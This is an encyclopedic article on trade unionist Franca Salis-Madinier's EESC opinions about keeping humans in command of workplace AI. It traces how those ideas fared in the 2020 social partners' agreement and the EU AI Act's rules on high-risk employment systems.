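# Franca Salis-Madinier on human command of AI at work and the EU AI Act

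## 2017 and 2018: the human-in-command principle and its use for work

Franca Salis-Madinier is a French trade unionist who has drafted several opinions on artificial intelligence and work for the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of the European Union. She belongs to the CFDT, one of France's large trade union confederations. She argues that people must stay in command of AI at work, and that this takes binding law and negotiation with workers as well as ethics codes. The main such law is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which permits high-risk AI systems, including many that employers use to hire, manage or dismiss workers, only if set obligations are met. The EESC had already adopted the principle of human command in 2017, and Salis-Madinier applied it to work in 2018.

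In 2018 she sat in the EESC's Workers' Group. By February 2025 she was a vice-president of that group and a national secretary of CFDT Cadres, the CFDT's organisation for managers and professionals. Both titles appear in CESE's *IA* (2025), the programme of a public debate at France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council. A conference programme from WAPES (2025), the world association of public employment services, also lists her as vice-president of the EESC section for employment, social affairs and citizenship.

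### How the EESC works

CESI's *New term of office for the European Economic and Social Committee* describes the EESC as a consultative body of employers' organisations, trade unions and representatives of other interests. Its members sit in three groups: Employers, Workers and Civil Society Organisations. For each opinion, the Committee appoints a member as rapporteur, sometimes with a co-rapporteur from another group. The rapporteur drafts the text and takes it through a specialised section and then the plenary, where members can still amend it before they vote.

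An adopted opinion is therefore a collective text. The rapporteur influences its topics and line of argument, but any one sentence may have been included to win another member's vote.

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, amend and adopt them. These institutions must consult the EESC in some fields and may consult it in others, but its opinions are not binding. The Committee can also issue opinions on its own initiative.

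### Muller's principle of 2017

The phrase "human in command" comes from the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an own-initiative opinion by Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the Workers' Group, and not from Salis-Madinier. Robohub's *Livestream* (2017) announced a plenary debate with conflicting views, especially on whether robots should have legal personality. The plenary nevertheless adopted the opinion on 31 May 2017 by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions, according to the Polish edition in the Official Journal, the EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017).

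Work was one of the opinion's eleven areas of concern, which also included privacy and warfare. The Committee called for an ethical code, standards to test AI systems against, and a review of existing EU legislation. It rejected legal personality for robots because manufacturers who could shift liability onto a machine would have less reason to prevent harm.

Muller explained in the EESC's press release *Artificial Intelligence* that the principle means "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times". Beyond this technical control, people should also decide "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", including which tasks to hand over, if any. She gave jobs, care and medical decisions as examples of what people might not want a machine to take on.

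The adopted text defines human in command more narrowly, as control over the machine, which is only the first part of the principle. Members covered the second part without using the term. They wrote that someone has to settle which decisions AI may take, and that governments and the social partners (employers' organisations and trade unions) can shape the use of AI at work and should consider which tasks people want to go on doing themselves. In one passage they did apply the term to the workplace, writing that workers should help to develop the systems they will work with, so that they keep enough autonomy and control. The two-part principle is therefore Muller's reading of her own opinion, and the text supports it reasonably well. The EESC (2019) again mentioned only control when it restated the principle in a position paper.

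Muller's own use of the phrase also shifted. Solal (2018) reported in *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* that in June 2018 Muller proposed that people should make high-risk decisions, with a machine's help at most. In other cases a machine could decide, provided that a person "in command" could explain the reasons for the decision.

An example shows why the two parts need separating. Suppose a company receives 400 applications for one post. Software scores and ranks the applicants, and a recruiter approves the list before anyone is invited to interview. The recruiter can strike out a name or discard the whole ranking, and so has some control over the software. Even this control is doubtful if the recruiter cannot tell why applicant 12 ranks above applicant 200 and has no time to read the files near the bottom.

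A human who signs off every output satisfies at most the first part of the principle. Somebody decided months earlier that software would rank applicants, for which posts, and what would count in their favour. Approving each list gives the recruiter, the applicants and the workforce no say in that decision.

The AI Act's later duty of human oversight, which requires that people be able to monitor, override or stop a high-risk system in use, likewise concerns the first part. In remarks published by the EESC, Muller complained that the draft Act lacked "the human prerogative of decision making". The phrase is broad, which has made it easy to share. The EESC reported that Isabel Yglesias Julià, a member of the Employers' Group, also invoked it while presenting a counter-opinion to a later text by Salis-Madinier.

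### Two opinions on work in 2018

As rapporteur, Salis-Madinier drafted two EESC opinions in 2018 that applied the human-in-command principle to the workplace. The demands in them are the Committee's.

Austria, which was about to take over the Council presidency, requested the first opinion, SOC/578, the EESC's *EU concepts for transition management in a digitalised world of work* (2018). Salis-Madinier's co-rapporteur was Ulrich Samm of the Employers' Group. The plenary adopted it on 11 July by 151 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions, according to the French text, the EESC's *Les concepts de l'UE en matière de gestion des transitions* (2018). The second, INT/845, was an own-initiative opinion on AI and jobs. It passed on 19 September by 183 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions, according to the Italian text, the EESC's *L'intelligenza artificiale* (2018).

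In SOC/578 the EESC extended human command to the whole process of digitalisation. Machines were to serve people, and people were to keep control of some matters: taking responsibility, judging contested or ethical cases, and dealing with irrational behaviour. The Committee said the principle could guide future regulation. Members also welcomed "collaborative" robots that could make daily work less stressful, and they thought well-designed software might make recruitment fairer but biased software could make discrimination worse.

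Both opinions relied mainly on consultation to give workers a voice in whether and how employers introduce AI, and neither asked for a new law on AI at work. SOC/578 called for employers to inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing new technology, and for collective bargaining over the changes that follow. The Committee pointed out that the EU directive on European works councils, which represent employees in multinational companies, already required such consultation. In INT/845, the Committee asked for existing texts to be applied and strengthened, including the 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees and the social partners' 1985 joint declaration on new technologies.

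This only partly meets the second part of Muller's principle. Consultation obliges an employer to hear the workforce before deciding, but the decision remains the employer's. Bargaining can achieve more where a union is strong enough to bargain. INT/845 also called for wider public debate on the role society wants to give AI, at work and elsewhere. That comes closer to the question of whether to use AI at all, but the Committee did not explain how such a debate would bind a company.

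Only INT/845 calls for a transition fund. The Commission had proposed extending the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which helps people who lose their jobs in large restructurings, to employees and self-employed people who lose work because of digitalisation. The Committee saw this as a step towards a full European transition fund that would help to anticipate restructuring as well as soften it. It did not propose an amount for the fund, and it had reason to be careful about forecasts, since the studies it reviewed put the share of threatened jobs between 9% and 54%. In SOC/578, the Committee instead asked for adequate resources in the EU budget after 2020, and for negotiations in industries and companies over how to share the productivity gains from digital technology.

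In both opinions, the Committee also wanted the engineers who build the systems to be trained in ethics, and SOC/578 added the humanities. INT/845 warned that without such training, designers might create a "digital Taylorism", in which software writes the instructions and people carry them out. The term refers to the engineer Frederick Taylor, who broke factory work into timed steps that management prescribed.

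The same worry leads the Committee, in INT/845, to call it ethically unacceptable for an AI system to constrain a human being, or for a person to carry out a machine's orders, with software dictating the tasks, the method and the deadline. *Artificial intelligence*, the EESC's English summary of the opinion, refers to drawing "a line in the sand" between workers and intelligent machines. The line concerns who directs whom, so even an order-picking program that worked exactly as its maker intended would cross it if the picker had no say in how to do the job.

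The Committee asked for this line in the ethical guidelines that the Commission was then preparing, not in a law. Agence Europe's *EESC calls for safeguards on AI and interaction between human beings* (2018) reports that the Committee repeated the request in a press release on 5 October. Timing probably explains much of the focus on guidelines. The Commission had announced them in April, when an AI law was still years away, and Muller had told Solal that the Commission's April plan took up nearly all of her suggestions.

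But guidelines were a weak instrument for the purpose, because workers could not enforce them. The Committee thought some employers were already going too far, and cited press reports on logistics centres where algorithms set tasks and times and measured performance as people worked. As a partial remedy, INT/845 proposed a European observatory to monitor how organisations, including companies, applied the guidelines, but the Committee did not propose any penalties.

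The EESC did make legal proposals in INT/845. It wanted clearer legal liability for accidents with autonomous machines and a more ambitious approach under the EU's product liability directive. It also urged governments and social partners to use a provision in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that lets member states set more specific rules on employees' data by statute or collective agreement. New tools made it possible to watch workers constantly, and the Committee left it to social dialogue, meaning information, consultation and bargaining between employers and unions, to decide what surveillance was proportionate. It noted that platform workers had a worse form of the same problem, because algorithms set their pay, online reputation and access to tasks by criteria that nobody explained to them.

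The single vote against each of the two opinions does not show that employers and unions agreed about AI at work. The Committee asked for guidelines, training, a fund paid for by the EU and better use of existing laws, and little of this would have cost employers much. When Salis-Madinier returned to the subject in 2025, the EESC recorded a plenary vote of 142 to 103, with 14 abstentions.

### The CFDT Cadres declaration of November 2018

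Two months after the vote on INT/845, the national committee of CFDT Cadres met in Paris on 15 and 16 November to discuss AI, and the organisation's national secretariat issued a declaration titled "L'Humain aux commandes" (the human in command). The declaration, which appears in CFDT Cadres' brochure *Intelligence artificielle* (2018), does not mention Salis-Madinier by name but draws on her work. The secretariat cited the EESC opinions for which "the CFDT" had been rapporteur and repeated several of their sentences almost word for word, including the warning about digital Taylorism.

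The brochure is not purely a document of 2018. CFDT Cadres added boxes to the declaration, and two of these describe events of June 2019: a Commission consultation on ethical requirements for trustworthy AI, and the start of negotiations between the European social partners on digitalisation. Other boxes carry no date. One of them proposes a European certificate for trustworthy companies, modelled on the EU's ethical guidelines, and since the final guidelines came out only in April 2019, that proposal is probably a later addition too. The declaration proper consists of nine priorities:

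1. an AI that leaves nobody by the wayside;
2. an AI that goes hand in hand with social progress;
3. an active and informed role for managers and professionals;
4. ethics training for engineers and experts;
5. transparent algorithms;
6. a better balance of women and men in digital courses;
7. an overhaul of initial and lifelong training;
8. social dialogue at every level;
9. continued union vigilance over changes in work.

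Most of this restates the EESC opinions for a French audience, but the third priority is more particular to CFDT Cadres. Its members are often the people who introduce a new system into a team, and the secretariat argued that they could steer these changes, notably in recruitment, if they had training and real freedom to act. In the declaration, the union also complained that consultation and negotiation over the effects of AI were not taking place, and asked for a broad public consultation in France to write ethical guidelines specifically for work.

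The demand that the human stay "aux commandes" comes under the fifth priority, transparency. The secretariat wanted clear lines between what falls to people and what falls to the machine, and it wanted people to keep control of the system and correct its biases and malfunctions. This is the first part of Muller's principle. The second part comes under the eighth priority, where CFDT Cadres wanted workers and their representatives involved before a technology is introduced, through company works councils and industry-level bargaining.

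CFDT Cadres adopted the EESC's definition of transparency from INT/845. Employers must explain in understandable terms the parameters and criteria behind a system's decisions, but they need not publish its code, and a person must always be able to turn to another human being. For the applicant in 200th place, an explanation is more useful than source code, which few job-seekers could do anything with. An applicant who learns that a two-year gap in employment lowered their score can dispute it.

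It may also be the harder demand to meet. The EESC had acknowledged in 2017 that neural networks, which learn patterns from data, are often black boxes even to their developers. An employer could publish the code of such a system and still be unable to say why it ranked one applicant above another. Read strictly, the CFDT Cadres definition would keep such a tool out of recruitment until someone could state its criteria, but the declaration does not draw that conclusion.

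## 2019 and 2020: which problems need law and which can be left to ethics codes

The ethical guidelines in which the EESC had hoped to see a line between workers and machines came out in April 2019. A group of 52 experts from industry, universities and civil society wrote them for the Commission, as AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019) recounts. They set seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which the Commission endorsed in a communication the same month:

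1. human agency and oversight;
2. technical robustness and safety;
3. privacy and data governance;
4. transparency;
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
6. societal and environmental well-being;
7. accountability.

The seven requirements were voluntary. Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, explains why the Commission preferred not to make them binding. The GDPR had taken effect only in 2018, so officials could hardly present it as outdated already. Technology companies were publishing their own ethics codes, and industry warned that legislation would stifle innovation and push Europe further behind. The Commission therefore began with a pilot phase, in which organisations tested a list for assessing their systems against the requirements.

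This voluntary approach was losing support before the EESC had commented on it. In June 2019 the same expert group, about half of whose members came from industry, recommended new legal safeguards. It wanted public bodies to be required to follow the guidelines, and it asked the Commission to consider compulsory assessments and effective redress in the private sector. A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, then president-elect of the Commission, promised legislation on AI.

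### The Committee's reply

On 3 June, the Commission asked the EESC for its view. Salis-Madinier was rapporteur for the reply, *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (INT/887, 2019). The plenary adopted it on 30 October by 198 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions, so the demands in it are the Committee's.

The argument is that AI is a tool that brings risks as well as benefits, so the EU has to regulate its use and establish who is responsible for it. The Committee wanted the EU to work with everyone concerned to decide which problems could be left to codes of ethics, self-regulation and voluntary commitments, and which needed legislation, with authorities to supervise it and penalties for breaking it. Existing law applied in every case, and members named data protection, product liability, consumer protection, non-discrimination, professional qualifications and the duty to inform and consult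 workers.

The Committee did not finish sorting the problems that need law from those that can be left to ethics codes. It gave no example of a problem for which a code would be enough, and it often asked for "rules" or "standards" without saying whether they should be law.

The Committee's firmest demand was for clear liability rules, as a priority, that assign responsibility to a person or a legal entity such as a company. It doubted that oversight alone would settle who was responsible, because nobody can explain the decisions of machine-learning systems in simple terms and developers keep updating the systems. For example, a software firm built the software that ranked 400 job applicants, the employer chose the criteria and a recruiter approved the list. If the ranking turns out to be discriminatory, each can blame the others. The Committee also asked the Commission to examine whether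 companies could insure AI systems.

Members also wanted the EU to adapt its product liability rules, which make a producer pay for harm from a defective product even when the producer is not at fault. The change would have helped consumers more than workers, because the rules cover injury and property damage but not, for example, a promotion missed because of a faulty score.

On safety, the Committee called for European standards and clear norms to stop machines from injuring people working beside them. It cited an international standard on collaborative robots, which includes guidelines for laying out a shared workspace. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, so part of this demand could have been met without legislation.

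The Committee also wanted workers to learn how to stop a machine in an emergency, which members called the "emergency brake principle". The principle suits a robot arm better than a scoring program, because a worker can see that the arm is about to hit someone, while the harm from a bad score may appear months later in a pay review. The Committee did not say what would protect a worker who stopped a production line because of a false alarm.

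As in 2018, the Committee wanted employers to inform and consult workers and their representatives. It wanted them to do this before introducing AI that was likely to change how work is organised or how managers supervise, evaluate and recruit. It again relied on existing duties to consult, and asked the Commission to promote social dialogue.

People must also keep "the freedom to decide differently from the AI system". But a recruiter has little freedom to reject an AI system's ranking of candidates if a manager always demands reasons for rejecting it but never for following it.

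On the black-box problem, the Committee said that systems had to be explainable, but that where deep learning made this impossible, it was enough to tell users about the system's limits and risks. It allowed no such exception for systems that manage, evaluate or monitor workers. Their parameters had to be known and their workings transparent. The stricter passage does not mention recruitment, however, so a rejected applicant might be told only about the software's limits and risks.

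### What a code can do for a worker

The difference between a code and a law shows when a company ignores its own commitments. Suppose the recruiting employer has signed the guidelines, but its software marks down gaps in employment, which are more common among women because of parental leave. An applicant can complain that this is unfair under the guidelines, and a conscientious employer may correct it. But the guidelines give her no right to an answer, and if the company breaches them, no court can award her compensation and no authority can fine it. Under EU equal treatment law, she can bring a claim for indirect discrimination whether or not the company has signed a code, and the employer may have to justify the criterion.

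Law also has weaknesses here, because the applicant must first find out that the gap counted against her, and few people will go to court over one rejected application. The Committee recognised part of this problem and wanted the EU to adapt anti-discrimination law to algorithmic profiling and, if necessary, strengthen its enforcement. It also wanted equality bodies, which member states set up to promote equal treatment, to monitor AI systems. An equality body with access to all 400 applications could find a pattern that no single applicant can see.

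One advantage of codes is that they can be written faster than laws. The Commission appointed its expert group in June 2018 and had final guidelines ten months later, while the AI Act took three years from proposal to adoption. A code can also serve as a trial version of a law. The guidelines proved useful to the legislators, and Smuha points out that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems resemble them.

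Its defenders can also say that a code fits a particular industry better and that people follow rules more willingly if they have agreed to them. A statute that covers hospitals, warehouses and banks has to be general, while the people who run a warehouse know which systems they use and what goes wrong with them. But the people a code affects may not all have agreed to it. In December 2019 the French employers' organisation MEDEF published an ethical approach to AI that its *Les enjeux de l'IA* (2021) describes as "by and for companies". Such a text has the consent of companies but not of the workers their systems affect.

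Voluntary commitments probably work best where employers and workers want the same thing. An employer loses money on software that picks poor candidates, so it has a reason to test for accuracy. But it may gain from software that tracks workers' every pause, and a promise not to track them is easy to drop. INT/887 is fairly weak on surveillance, where interests diverge most. The Committee asked for "particular attention" to the misuse of AI in personnel management and for frequent reviews of the GDPR, but it proposed no new limit on what employers may monitor.

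Trade unionists could want law without rejecting the guidelines. UNI Europa (2019), a federation of service workers' unions, supported a "humans-in-command approach" and listed the guidelines among several particularly valuable contributions.

### The trusted-AI certificate

INT/887 mixes law with voluntary measures. In it, the EESC proposed a European trusted-AI Business Certificate for companies that comply with all the rules, with criteria drawn partly from the expert group's assessment list. It had already suggested a European AI certification or label in 2017, and its January 2019 position paper presented labels as a competitive advantage.

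The focus on the company was new. The Committee recommended relying more on trustworthy companies and professionals than on algorithms. CFDT Cadres, Salis-Madinier's union, made the same recommendation in almost the same words in its brochure, so the idea evidently passed between the union and the opinion, whichever came first.

The Committee also called for a product certification system, with standard tests that would let companies state that their systems were reliable and safe. In the plan described in CDE Almería's *The EESC proposes a certification for artificial intelligence products*, an independent body, perhaps an agency or a consortium, would test systems for bias, robustness and safety, and companies could use the certificate as proof.

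This account refers to a single certificate, but testing a product and certifying a company are different tasks. A developer may sell a scoring program that passes every test, and an employer may then use it to dismiss people without a hearing. Only a certificate for the employer could cover how the program is used. Developers also keep updating their systems, and the Committee did not say how often anyone would retest them.

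As the Committee described it, the certificate would be voluntary. A company that obeyed the law but didn't apply would lose only a marketing advantage, and a company that broke the law would face the same penalties whether or not it had applied. The certificate would therefore add requirements only where its criteria went beyond the law, and only for companies that chose to apply.

Those companies would want the certificate mainly to please customers, so it would help consumers more than workers. Consumers can avoid an uncertified product, but employers choose workplace software, and staff cannot switch to another system. A union could still bargain for a promise from the employer to buy only certified systems.

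Salis-Madinier spoke for herself at an EESC conference in Helsinki on 21 November 2019, three weeks after the vote. European Interest quoted her as saying that AI needed to be "guided, shaped and anticipated by social and civil dialogue", with policy-makers, social partners, consumers, NGOs and researchers all involved. She emphasised neither penalties nor certificates. A closing remark at a conference is weak evidence of a considered view, but it fits INT/887, in which the Committee wanted dialogue to settle even which problems need law and which can be left to codes.

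### The social partners' agreement of June 2020

Three European employers' organisations (BusinessEurope, SMEunited and CEEP) and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) signed a framework agreement on digitalisation on 22 June 2020, after a year of talks. According to a CFDT Cadres brochure, the CFDT took part in the talks and sat on the drafting committee. The brochure does not name the CFDT's representative, so the agreement cannot count as evidence of Salis-Madinier's own view.

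The European Social Partners (2020) devote one of the agreement's four chapters to AI and "the human in control principle". The French version, *Accord-cadre des partenaires sociaux européens relatif à la transformation numérique* (2021), uses "l'humain aux commandes", a phrase that also appears in the title of the CFDT Cadres brochure. The English wording describes the chapter more accurately, since it mostly concerns control over machines in use. Under the agreement, human control "should be guaranteed in the workplace", and AI should be lawful, robust and in line with agreed ethical standards.

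The detailed provisions are weaker, because the signatories placed them under the heading "Measures to be considered". They include checks for erroneous output, protection from unfair bias, and a risk assessment that covers psychological safety and cognitive fatigue as well as physical injury. Where an employer uses AI to recruit, evaluate, promote or dismiss, a worker "can make a request for human intervention" or contest the decision, but the agreement does not oblige the employer to grant the request.

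Its more original part is a five-stage procedure. Management and workers' representatives first explore the subject together, then map the opportunities and risks, agree on a digital strategy, adopt measures (possibly after a pilot), and monitor the results. Representatives are to receive the information and facilities they need to take part.

This comes closer to Muller's question of whether and how to use AI, since workers would have a say before the company fixed its strategy. But a union would have no veto over a system it opposed, and the signatories also wrote that changes in work organisation should respect "employers' prerogatives" alongside workers' interests.

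Legal commentators differed over the value of such a procedure. David Mangan, in Wolters Kluwer's *Re: The Future of Work*, welcomed the agreement but objected that it offered only a process. Senatori (2020) considered the procedural approach one of the agreement's most promising innovations. In France, Amauger-Lattes (2021) argued that social dialogue suits AI particularly well, and that the agreement's method fits it better than the existing framework for compulsory bargaining. The procedure gives workers very little if their workplace has no representatives with the time and expertise to go through its five stages.

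The agreement binds its signatories only loosely. Under Article 155 of the EU treaty, the Council can turn such an agreement into EU law if the signatories jointly ask and the subject falls within the EU's powers over social policy. Otherwise, national employers' organisations and unions implement it through their own procedures. The 2020 signatories chose national implementation. Their members undertook to promote and implement measures "where necessary" within three years, by 22 June 2023 according to ETUC's *Accord-cadre des partenaires sociaux européens sur le guide d'interprétation de la numérisation* (2022).

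Members also had to report on their progress. If a country's organisations had reported or implemented nothing after four years, the European signatories would work with them on "the best way forward". There is no penalty, and an applicant or employee gains an enforceable right only if a national law or collective agreement turns the text into one.

Employers and unions described the agreement differently. BusinessEurope's *EU social partners reach agreement on digitalisation* says it enables employers and unions to introduce digital strategies in partnership. From the union side, the Social Europe article *How digitalisation must be harnessed to save jobs* concludes that companies should not buy or use technology that violates human control. The agreement permits that reading, but an employer that ignored it would face no sanction.

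ETUC wanted legislation as well as the agreement. On 2 July 2020, ten days after the signing, its executive committee adopted the *Résolution de la CES sur les stratégies européennes en matière d'intelligence artificielle* (2020), which calls for a European legal framework covering labour and trade union rights as well as ethical rules. In France, the CFDT (2024) later reported that more and more collective agreements dealt with AI's effects on jobs and skills, but that there were still too few given how widely employers had introduced the technology.

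## 2020 to 2024: work-related AI as high-risk, and the gaps she saw in the AI Act

While employers and unions were still negotiating their agreement on digitalisation, the European Commission was preparing the AI law that von der Leyen had promised. It set out its plans on 19 February 2020 in a white paper, published in French as *Livre blanc sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2020). It wanted new binding requirements mainly for high-risk AI. Generally, an application would be high-risk only if both the sector, such as health or transport, and the use were risky. But the Commission wanted to treat recruitment and other uses that affect workers' rights as high-risk in every sector.

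In July 2020, the trade union confederation ETUC (2020) asked for AI that affects workers' rights and working conditions to be classified as high-risk in principle. Salis-Madinier herself appears to have made no public statement asking for this before April 2021. She later wrote that CFDT Cadres had supported regulation in its replies to consultations, but she did not say what it had proposed on classification.

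The CFDT was one of 20 trade union organisations among more than 1,215 respondents to the Commission's consultation on the white paper. Odile Chagny, a researcher at the French trade unions' institute IRES, quotes its reply (Chagny 2025, in *Règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle*). The CFDT wanted employers to assess an AI system in advance through "a well-informed social dialogue", with full transparency about its effects on working conditions. This demand concerns who takes part in the assessment, not which systems the law should classify as high-risk.

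### How the Act sorts systems by risk

The Commission presented its draft on 21 April 2021, and the final Act keeps its basic structure. The Act bans a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or personality). High-risk systems are legal but come with set duties. For chatbots and some other systems, companies mainly have to make clear that people are dealing with AI. Most remaining software carries few duties or none. During the negotiations, legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

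Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment. The provider, which develops the system or places it on the market, must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and design it for human oversight. The deployer, usually the employer, must follow the instructions for use and put someone in charge of oversight. Chagny notes that an employer can become a provider by adapting a system, for example by training a model further on the company's own trades.

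The employment entry in the European Commission's *Annexes à la Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2021) covered recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation, and the monitoring and evaluation of workers. The legislators kept all of these and added other decisions on the terms of employment, but they limited task allocation to cases where it depends on a person's behaviour or traits. An order-picking program that assigned tasks only by shelf location could therefore fall outside the entry, unless it also measured the pickers' performance.

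### The guide to AI at the workplace

Salis-Madinier gave her fullest account of the draft in *A guide to Artificial Intelligence at the workplace*, an English report that carries the EESC's name. She condensed it from her French book, *Le guide de l'intelligence artificielle au travail*, published on 6 January 2022. The English version is undated, but she describes France's EU presidency, which began in January 2022, as upcoming, so she probably finished it in December 2021. She signed the report, so it is better evidence of her own views than a Committee opinion would be, although in places she writes on behalf of CFDT Cadres or trade unions generally.

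She welcomed the draft as a sound legal framework and wrote that "anything goes" was no longer the norm. She objected mainly that its transparency rules helped "users", which in the draft meant the organisations using a system. For example, an employer would receive instructions for its recruitment software, but the applicants it ranked would receive no information. The main exception was that companies would have to tell people when they used emotion recognition on them or sorted them by biometric data, such as facial features. She also complained that the draft implicitly accepted many tools for monitoring employees without addressing whether they were valid or compatible with European values.

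Other critics agreed with her on this. ETUC's *Commission's proposal for a regulation on Artificial Intelligence* says in its title that the draft "fails to address the workplace dimension". Social Europe's *Artificial intelligence and workers' rights* (2021) warned that the draft risked excluding the social partners.

Salis-Madinier also objected that providers would certify their own compliance before selling a system, and she wanted the Act to require assessment by independent bodies. An outside auditor has less to gain from a favorable result than the provider does, though a provider that pays for the audit can choose a lenient firm.

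Her most demanding proposal was a conditional ban, which went further than CFDT Cadres had in 2018. She wrote that a system that cannot explain its decision must be tested and audited for respect of fundamental rights, and that its use should be illegal if this is impossible. Unions, she wrote, must insist on this wherever AI affects workers, for example in recruitment, promotion or access to training.

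The proposal could allow a black-box system that passes an audit. An auditor can check whether a neural network rejects women more often than men without knowing how it reaches each score. But the applicant in 200th place would learn only that the software treats men and women alike, not why it ranked her so low. Elsewhere in the guide, Salis-Madinier wants all algorithmic decisions that affect workers to be explainable, and independent bodies to audit the algorithms as well. Read literally, the demand for explainability would rule out the same system, and she does not reconcile the two passages.

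### Amazon and Deliveroo

Her main example of bias is Amazon's recruitment software, which Amazon trained on CVs received over ten years and which rated applicants from one to five stars. It favoured under-qualified men and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Salis-Madinier writes in one passage that Amazon suspended the software in 2015, and in another that it ended the project in 2018.

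Comparing men's and women's scores could have revealed the bias, which supports her demand for audits. The case is weaker evidence that the auditor must be independent, because Amazon itself dropped the software. But Amazon was testing a tool for its own recruitment, and a company that wants to sell such a tool has less reason to look for faults.

The Deliveroo case shows that a system can be unfair even when it works as intended. The company's Italian platform let its best-rated riders book working hours first. It lowered riders' ratings for absence, whatever the reason, which put riders who joined a strike at a disadvantage. Three unions affiliated to the Italian confederation CGIL sued, and on 31 December 2020 a court in Bologna ordered Deliveroo to pay them €50,000. The court did not order the company to change the algorithm, perhaps because Deliveroo had stopped using it in November.

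The unions won without an AI law, so Salis-Madinier had good reason to devote much of the guide to rights workers already had. In an interview in the guide, Abel Gouttenoire, a social-law analyst at the CFDT, explained that a rejected applicant can use the GDPR to request the data and analysis behind a score. The employer normally has a month to reply. Gouttenoire added that very few labour lawyers used this right.

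### Questions for staff representatives

For representatives who want to assess a system before their employer introduces it, the guide has eight questions, here in shortened form:

1. Does the company or administration use AI?
2. Who decided to introduce the system, and why? Who designed and bought it, and by what criteria?
3. Whom does it help, and how many people?
4. Whom could it harm?
5. Whom does it exclude, and which rights could people lose?
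6. How did the employer reach the decision, and whom did it consult?
7. Who owns the data, and who can use it?
8. Do users and employees take part in the design?

It can be hard to tell even whether the company uses AI because, as Salis-Madinier points out, employers often add it to existing software. Several of her questions are about the decision to introduce the system, and none is about whether a person checks the output. The decision to introduce a system is the part of human command that the AI Act's duty of oversight leaves out. In a box on human rights, she calls it "Question Zero": whether people want to allow a particular system or use at all, and on what conditions. Her possible answers include a moratorium and a ban.

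But a representative who asks all eight questions still cannot stop a system. Vincent Gimeno, a CFDT representative at the telecoms company Orange, told Salis-Madinier that management had never consulted staff representatives about AI, and that CFDT Orange wanted the social partners to give a "go" or a "veto" before any deployment. In her own recommendations, she asks for dialogue before AI is introduced, but not for a veto.

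She also supported company ethics committees, which could set limits on what machines do. Her example was the French insurer CNP Assurances, whose committee was set up in June 2020 and reports to the company's general secretariat and finance division. Salis-Madinier wrote that unions must be involved in such committees. Without them, management would be checking its own decisions, a problem similar to the one she saw in self-certification.

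### The EESC in 2021 and the CFDT in 2023

The EESC had adopted its opinion on the draft Act on 22 September 2021, with Muller as rapporteur. The vote was 225 to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to the German text, *KI-Verordnung* (2021). The Committee went further than Salis-Madinier on some points. It recommended compulsory third-party assessment for all high-risk AI, not only at work, and a complaints mechanism for people harmed by AI, according to the summary on its *Regulation on artificial intelligence* page. It also wanted the Act to reserve certain decisions for humans.

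The Committee was warier of the high-risk list than she was. According to the EESC's *AI in Europe*, members warned that listing practices such as using AI to score or even fire workers could make them seem normal. The danger is real, since a vendor could advertise its dismissal software as compliant with EU law. But taking such software off the list would only free it from the high-risk duties, so the objection is an argument for a ban. The Commission's draft had already partly addressed the worry in a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no duties of its own. The recital stated that high-risk status does not make a use lawful under other legislation, and the final Act keeps this point.

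By late 2023 the Parliament, the Council and the Commission were negotiating the final text, and France was among the governments resisting strict rules for general-purpose models. On 5 December the CFDT issued *Règlement européen sur l'IA* (Mathieu, 2023), a statement by Luc Mathieu, one of its national secretaries. Mathieu objected that France was increasingly setting innovation against regulation, and asked the government to support ambitious European rules. He spoke for the confederation, and the statement does not mention Salis-Madinier.

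Mathieu also observed that the draft created no new rights, and he wanted social dialogue and collective bargaining to accompany it. His observation fits the Commission's draft better than the Parliament's 2023 version, which would have required employers to consult workers' representatives.

### What the final Act changed

The Act became law in the summer of 2024. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 but were later delayed. In the guide, Salis-Madinier described interview software that scores a candidate's vocabulary, voice and facial expressions. She said its results had no scientific basis and asked for regulation. The legislators went further, and Article 5 bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

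Chagny explains that the Commission's guidelines extend this ban to recruitment and limit the safety exception to protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use the exception to catch thieves. But the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Software that scores a candidate's vocabulary is still legal as a high-risk system, and the ban does not cover detecting physical states such as fatigue.

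The AI Act only partly addressed her complaint about transparency. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at work, and to tell applicants if such a system helps make decisions about them. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

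The Act gives workers' representatives no right to consultation. According to industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, the negotiators moved consultation to a recital. Chagny adds that the duty to inform applies only when the employer introduces the system, although many systems change afterwards. The CFDT's demands at its 2022 congress in Lyon included regular consultation on algorithms that evolve, a right for works councils to commission expert reviews of them, and a human decision whenever the outcome affects workers (CFDT, 2026).

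French law goes further than the Act on consultation. A works council has a right to be consulted on new technology and can bring in an expert. In 2022, a court in Pontoise ruled that the introduction of new technology was enough to justify calling in an expert, without proof of its effects on working conditions. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre required consultation before a pilot phase under real conditions.

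Salis-Madinier had written that humans must have the last say. Article 14 partly provides for this by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that their overseers can understand the systems' limits, disregard their output and stop them. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Chagny describes the approach as "human-in-command", but an overseer can only decline to use the system in a particular case. The employer still decides whether to adopt the system, and workers gain no general right to a human decision.

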